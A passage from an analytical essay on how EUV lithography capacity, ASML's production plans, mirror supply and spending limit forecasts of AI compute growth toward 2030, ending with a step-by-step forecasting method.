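Weak links should have two more specific effects. Spending money on a part that is already ahead should achieve little, and progress should speed up when the slowest part catches up. Acemoglu and colleagues looked for the first effect across industries, with disputed results. Lithography offers better evidence for the second, since sales of 248-nanometre tools rose once chemists had largely solved the problems with the resists for those tools. National statistics are too coarse to show such an event because they don't record when a resist became usable or which lens could not be put to use without it.

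## What the dependency means for forecasts of AI compute

Using sales data for individual AI chip models, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Finer printing accounts for only part of this growth. Some of it requires more of today's exposure tools, and some does not depend on lithography.

### Money, silicon and design

Higher spending accounts for a factor of about 1.7 in the 2.5-fold yearly growth, and better performance per dollar accounts for the rest. The spending figure is consistent with company accounts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the growth in capital spending by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, at about 70 per cent a year.

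Spending drove most of the growth in AI compute in 2024, but better chips contributed more than spending in 2025. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about 39 billion dollars of AI chips in 2023, 120 billion in 2024 and 196 billion in 2025, in 2025 prices. A dollar bought 23 per cent more performance in 2024 than in 2023, and 91 per cent more in 2025 than in 2024.

Finer printing contributed little to those better chips. Performance per dollar jumped as buyers moved from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to its Blackwell generation. Nvidia makes both on the same process node, according to Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview. Lower precision does not explain the jump either, because Epoch AI multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that works twice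 as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score. The remaining explanations are better designs, more silicon in each chip, and prices that rose less than performance.

Growth in AI compute can also be split into the number of chips and the performance of each, but the amount of silicon in a chip varies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that their combined computing power doubled. The average chip therefore became about 1.2 times as powerful. Nvidia's B200 already joins two pieces of silicon, and a coming model will join four, so some of the gain per chip comes from using more silicon.

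For lithography, silicon area is the better measure. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) projects that the area of AI chips will grow 1.65-fold a year and their efficiency 1.35-fold. Its early part has held up well. It put the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 18 million H100s by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million.

AI companies can get this extra silicon from new exposure tools or from tools that now print chips for phones and computers. In 2025 much of the existing capacity could still be shifted to AI. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced logic. They already used over 90 per cent of the advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit, and of the high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips and sits beside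 the processor. Epoch AI finds that memory rose from 52 to 63 per cent of the cost of AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while logic stayed at 13 or 14 per cent.

| Source of growth | What it needs from lithography |
|---|---|
| Denser transistors | new tools, or multiple patterning on existing ones |
| More wafers of logic and memory | more of the existing tools, or a larger share of their time |
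| Packaging that joins more chips | no leading-edge tools, but more wafers to fill the packages |
| Better chip, network and software design | nothing |
| Shorter number formats | nothing, though little room remains |
| Higher spending | depends on which of these it buys |

Design alone can improve performance a great deal. Patel says Blackwell systems outperform Hopper systems about 20-fold when running certain Chinese language models at 100 tokens (roughly, word fragments) a second. He attributes most of the difference to faster links between chips and other system design. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A forecast of peak operations per second may therefore understate how much useful work the chips can do.

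### A ceiling from counting EUV exposures

Companies measure AI data centres by the electric power they draw, so Patel asks how many EUV tools it takes to make the chips for one gigawatt. For Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, he counts about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 of memory. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through about 70 lithography steps, 20 of them with EUV, so these wafers alone need 1.1 million EUV passes. He puts the total for all the wafers at about 2 million. Even if each 5-nanometre wafer also took 20 passes, about 780,000 would remain for memory, or between four and five per wafer.

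The number of tools then follows from how fast each one works:

tools per gigawatt = passes per gigawatt / (wafers per hour × 8,760 hours × uptime)

Patel assumed that each tool processes 75 wafers an hour with 90 per cent uptime. At that rate, one tool makes about 590,000 passes a year, and producing a gigawatt of AI chips a year takes 3.4 tools, which he rounded to 3.5. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV tools at the time. He expected ASML to add 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and gradually more each year, reaching 100 in 2030. About 700 tools would be in use by the end of the decade, enough to print about 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they printed nothing else. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has talked of adding a gigawatt a week in 2030, which would take about a quarter of the tools.

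The figure of 75 wafers an hour is the least certain of these numbers. ASML rates its current NXE:3800E at over 220 and the previous model at 160. MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives 260 for the coming NXE:3800F. ASML's ratings assume a dose of 30 mJ/cm², but chipmakers may use a higher dose, which lengthens the exposure. Based on the timings implied by ASML's ratings, the NXE:3400C of 2019 would slow to 75 wafers an hour at a dose of about 69 mJ/cm², but an NXE:3800E would need well over 100. Tools also lose time to test wafers and to waiting for other machines, and uptime does not account for these losses. Patel says he left out improvements in throughput for simplicity. His figure is plausible for the oldest tools but probably too low for the average tool in 2030.

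The table keeps his figures of 700 tools, 90 per cent uptime and 2 million passes, but varies the tools' speed and the share that AI chips get.

| Average wafers per hour | AI gets 25% (gigawatts a year) | AI gets 50% | AI gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 52 | 103 | 207 |
| 110 | 76 | 152 | 304 |
| 150 | 103 | 207 | 414 |
| 220 | 152 | 304 | 607 |

The highest figure is nearly 12 times the lowest, but such errors affect forecast dates less than forecast quantities. If AI's need for silicon grows 1.65-fold a year, a supply limit three times as high delays the shortage by only about two years.

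The ceiling also depends on what buyers can afford. Patel puts the cost of a gigawatt at roughly $50 billion, so 200 gigawatts a year would cost $10 trillion. Total capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to Epoch AI. So buyers would probably run short of money before AI chips filled every EUV tool. Lithography can still limit AI sooner, because phones, computers and ordinary servers need the same tools and chipmakers cannot quickly move a tool from one use to another.

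### Printing AI chips on older tools

Chipmakers could avoid part of the shortage by using older processes. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip from 2020, does 312 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. The B100 does a little over 1,000 trillion, and some of that threefold gain came from design. Patel suggested that 7-nanometre factories, which can work without EUV, might add another 50 or 100 gigawatts.

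Dylan Patel agreed that this could happen if compute became valuable enough, but argued that the loss would be greater than the difference in raw speed. AI models run on many chips at once, and the Chinese company DeepSeek spread one of its models over 160 chips. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of that between racks. With less dense chips, more of the data has to travel over the slower links.

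That argument is sound, but the 20-fold gap between Hopper and Blackwell is weak evidence for it because both chips use the same process node. The gap shows how much engineers can gain from design alone, and they could apply some of those improvements to a new 7-nanometre chip. Patel accepts this for some improvements but not others.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in an interview published in July (ASML, 2026) that the company's chipmaking customers were adding a lot of capacity at 5, 4 and 3 nanometres to meet AI demand, while building up 2-nanometre production as fast as they could.

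Memory makers, which use about two fifths of EUV passes by Patel's figures, could also free some up. They have been replacing multiple patterning with single EUV exposures because these cost less, Fouquet told investors in Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). In a severe shortage, they could move some layers back to immersion tools. Moving all their EUV layers back would raise every figure in the table by roughly 60 per cent, but would require many more immersion tools, etching machines and clean rooms.

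### ASML's plans fell behind demand within months

Patel thought even very aggressive expansion would bring ASML to only a little over 100 EUV tools a year by 2030. ASML was soon planning to grow faster than that. In April 2026, RTÉ reported that the company expected to ship 60 of its standard EUV tools that year, a quarter more than in 2025, and would have capacity for 80 in 2027. By July, ASML (2026) had raised the 2026 figure to about 65. It planned 30 per cent more capacity for 2027 and was studying another 30 per cent for 2028, which would mean about 85 tools in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

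If ASML made 110 tools in 2028 and in each year after, chipmakers would have roughly 755 by the end of 2030, instead of Patel's 700. If its output kept growing by 30 per cent a year, they would have about 865. These totals assume that nobody retires an old machine.

Growth in the number of machines also understates growth in capacity. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, said on the July call that the planned 30 per cent increase in machines for 2027 would provide about 45 per cent more wafer capacity, because the company will stop shipping its slowest current model. According to ASML, customers are also buying upgrades for the machines they already have. Much of this is software, which improves output immediately and takes little machine time to install.

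Demand grew faster still. In July, Dassen had called 85 tools a good balance between what customers wanted and what ASML had asked of its suppliers. On 14 October, Fouquet said ASML's planned output would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers wanted to order tools for 2029 and even 2030. ASML was looking for ways to go beyond the extra 30 per cent in 2028, and in September it had begun building a second large campus in Eindhoven.

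A company with one product to sell has reason to describe demand as strong, and customers who fear a shortage may order more than they need. Still, other evidence also suggests that demand is strong. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up with AI* (2026) reports record quarterly sales of about 11.7 billion euros. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, puts the quarter's profit at 5 billion euros, up from 2.1 billion a year earlier. Fouquet says in an earnings-call transcript, *ASML Holding NV*, that chipmakers do not expect their own supply to meet demand until at least 2028.

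### Why money buys mirrors slowly

The price of an EUV tool hardly matters to the companies that buy AI chips. The three and a half tools needed to make the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre cost about 1.2 billion dollars, while the data centre and its chips cost 50 billion. If the price of the tools doubled and buyers had to pay for them in a single year, the data centre and its chips would cost about 2 per cent more. The real increase would be smaller, because the tools last for many years.

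Suppliers cannot quickly turn that willingness to pay into parts. Patel says an EUV tool has four main assemblies: the light source, the stage that carries the mask, the stage that carries the wafer, and the optics. More than 10,000 suppliers contribute to them, he says. He counts about 18 mirrors in each tool, so 65 tools a year need fewer than 1,200 mirrors, a volume better suited to specialised craft than to mass production. He guesses that ZEISS has fewer than a thousand people working on the mirrors, with skills that take new staff a long time to learn.

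Dassen said in July that ASML would no longer sell the NXE:3600D in 2027 because the machine uses particular optics from ZEISS and ASML would soon have none left. Customers still wanted 3-nanometre capacity, but ASML could not keep selling the model without those optics, so they will get newer machines instead.

ASML builds and tests each lithography tool in the Netherlands, then takes it apart, flies it to the customer, and reassembles and tests it there, which takes many months. The chip factory that houses it takes two to three years to build. By comparison, Patel says Amazon has built a data centre in eight months, and Epoch AI puts the time for a one-gigawatt data centre at about two years.

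Suppliers also have reasons to expand less than their customers ask. A new mirror plant has only one customer, and its owner bears the loss if demand falls before the plant has paid for itself. Patel says that AI companies state how much they need, Nvidia plans for somewhat less, and firms further down the supply chain plan for less again, sometimes half. These firms doubt that the demand will last because they have lived through several booms and busts. Long-term contracts can reduce this fear, and Fouquet says that chipmakers now have more of them with their own customers.

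Some of the limit therefore came from caution rather than physics. By using its existing clean rooms better, ASML found room for all the growth it announced in July. That weakens Patel's forecast for 2030. But the easy gains come first, and making well over 110 tools a year would probably require new buildings, staff and mirror-making equipment.

### Why forecasters disagree

Optimists expect AI compute to keep growing because earlier bottlenecks did not stop it. Dwarkesh Patel observed in the interview that people keep naming new limits on AI compute and companies keep finding ways around them. When the electricity grid could not supply data centres fast enough, companies installed gas turbines on site. Epoch AI dates the first major bottleneck in AI chips, advanced packaging, to late 2024 and early 2025, but the amount of compute sold kept growing rapidly throughout that period. People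 have also wrongly predicted limits to lithography since the 1970s, when one predicted limit was 1.4 micrometres. AI 2027 forecasts that the chips produced in 2027 will have about five times the combined computing power of those produced in 2025.

Dylan Patel argues that packaging, power and data centres were much simpler to expand than chipmaking. He expects ASML to be the bottleneck by 2028 or 2029, once companies have solved the problems that are quicker to fix. This is a good reason not to treat all past bottlenecks alike, since a power company can choose among turbines, batteries and different sites, while a chipmaker that needs an EUV mirror has one supplier.

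Epoch AI reaches a similar date by looking at spending. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. If they start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will use about 80 per cent within five years. After that, their growth depends on total production. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from about 1 trillion dollars. Epoch AI calls this unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon". It does not expect growth to stop suddenly, because chips keep improving and even constant spending adds to the stock of compute.

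According to Epoch AI, growth in the computing power sold each quarter has slowed from a peak of about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips ship in large numbers.

Much of the disagreement among forecasters arises because they don't say whether they mean the amount of compute or its rate of growth. The industry has many ways around an obstacle, so it will likely produce far more compute in 2030 than in 2026. But it also relies on single suppliers and faces long lead times and rising costs, so production is unlikely to still be growing 2.5-fold a year by then, unless AI itself lets suppliers work faster.

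### What AI researchers could speed up

AI does a growing amount of research work in software. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI. If similar agents worked on lithography, they might shorten its delays, but only the part that consists of thinking:

new duration = physical share + (thinking share / speed-up), as a fraction of the old duration

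By Patel's account, EUV took another five to seven years to get from working machines to mass production. If half of a six-year delay was spent thinking and AI did that part ten times faster, the delay would shrink to 3.3 years. If thinking took up only a fifth of the time, the delay would still be 4.9 years. Nobody has measured these shares, and they surely differ between software problems and problems in making mirrors.

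AI could help more by making some experiments unnecessary. A careful calculation could have revealed the optical flaw in calcium fluoride crystals before anyone designed a 157-nanometre lens. IBM's trouble with factory air is a harder case, because engineers did not know that the air mattered. An AI system with broad knowledge of acid catalysts might have identified the air as a possible cause, but someone would still have had to test wafers in filtered air.

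Other tests take a fixed amount of time. To show that a collector mirror survives 100 billion pulses at 50,000 pulses a second, engineers have to run the source for 23 days without a break. A chipmaker needs to print enormous numbers of contacts to learn whether fewer than three in 100 billion fail. Better models can extrapolate from shorter tests, but chipmakers have good reason to distrust an extrapolation when a rare fault could ruin their output.

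A more optimistic calculation starts from Bloom and colleagues' finding that the research effort behind Moore's law had to grow about 7 per cent a year to keep the trend going. A tenfold increase in effort would match about 34 years of growth at that rate. But they measure effort by dividing all research spending by a wage. Much of that spending goes on wafers, machines and materials, so AI agents could replace the labour without supplying everything the measure counts as effort.

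The quickest gains will probably come from software for tools that chipmakers already own. If AI helped engineers raise the output of 425 installed tools by 10 per cent, that would add as much capacity as 42 new tools, half the number ASML plans to make in 2027. AI would help less with a move to a new wavelength, because developers would have to make and test new mirrors, sources and resists. Even the larger masks for high-NA tools, which require no new physics, are not due in production until 2033.

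### A method for forecasting

A forecaster should first choose one quantity, such as the computing power sold in a year, and then list the parts needed to produce it, from the data centre down to the mirrors. For each part, the forecaster should note whether a substitute exists and how long it takes to add capacity. A substitute that factories already use deserves far more weight than one that exists only in a laboratory. The table applies this method to AI compute.

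| Part | Substitute | Time to add capacity or arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power | other sites, gas turbines on site | 8 months to about 2 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | ordinary memory, with far less bandwidth | 2 to 3 years for a new factory |
| Logic factories | older processes, capacity now used for phones | 2 to 3 years |
| EUV tools | immersion tools with multiple patterning, upgrades | orders already reach into 2028 |
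| EUV mirrors | none in volume production | probably several years |
| Larger masks for high-NA tools | two exposures joined at a seam | about 2033 |
| Wavelength below 13.5 nm | larger aperture | no date, probably after 2035 |

A forecaster should also record how much performance a substitute loses, as the entry for memory shows. According to Patel, ordinary memory stores three or four times as many bits on the same area of wafer as high-bandwidth memory. But a stack of the newest high-bandwidth memory delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second through 13 millimetres of the processor's edge, while ordinary memory delivers at most about 0.13. With ordinary memory, the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data, so the substitute suits only slow or undemanding work.

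Next, the forecaster converts each part's plans into the same unit and looks for the slowest part. Growth rates are often easier to compare than totals. ASML's plans would increase the number of EUV tools by 25 per cent, from about 340 at the end of 2026 to 425 a year later. Faster tool models and upgrades might bring the growth in wafer capacity to 35 per cent. If the computing power of each unit of silicon also grows 1.35-fold a year, as AI 2027 forecasts, AI compute can grow about 1.8-fold a year without taking capacity from other products.

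For AI chips to keep growing 2.5-fold, their share of EUV capacity would have to grow almost 1.4-fold every year. Patel expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026, which would take roughly 70 tools at the throughput he assumed, or a quarter of those installed when he spoke. Growing at that rate, AI's share would pass half by about 2029 and approach 90 per cent in 2030. If tools actually average 150 wafers an hour, AI's share in 2026 was about an eighth and would not reach half until about 2030.

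Projecting spending gives a similar range. If spending grows 70 per cent a year from 1 trillion dollars in 2026, it will pass 8 trillion in 2030, more than 5 per cent of world output even after allowing for economic growth. Two largely separate calculations therefore suggest that growth in compute will slow towards the end of the decade, though neither implies that it will stop. A large improvement in chip design, or a rapid shift to older manufacturing processes, would delay the slowdown.

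The last step is to forecast each technology separately from the system. Whether TSMC will use high-NA tools in production by 2030 is a separate question from how much AI compute the world will buy that year. A delay in high-NA should lower the compute forecast only a little, because TSMC can print the same layers with several exposures on standard EUV tools. A lasting problem at ZEISS should lower it much more, because no other company makes EUV mirrors in volume.

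For a single technology, past delays are a better guide than its developers' schedule. In Adner and Kapoor's sample, seven of the ten new tools outsold the older ones, taking six years on average. For the system as a whole, the trend is a better starting point, and a forecast should go below it only where a part has no good substitute and suppliers cannot expand before the forecast date. ASML plans to update its long-term outlook on 10 June 2027. If it plans for well over 110 tools a year, that would be a reason to expect fast growth to last longer, particularly if ZEISS has committed to supplying the mirrors.
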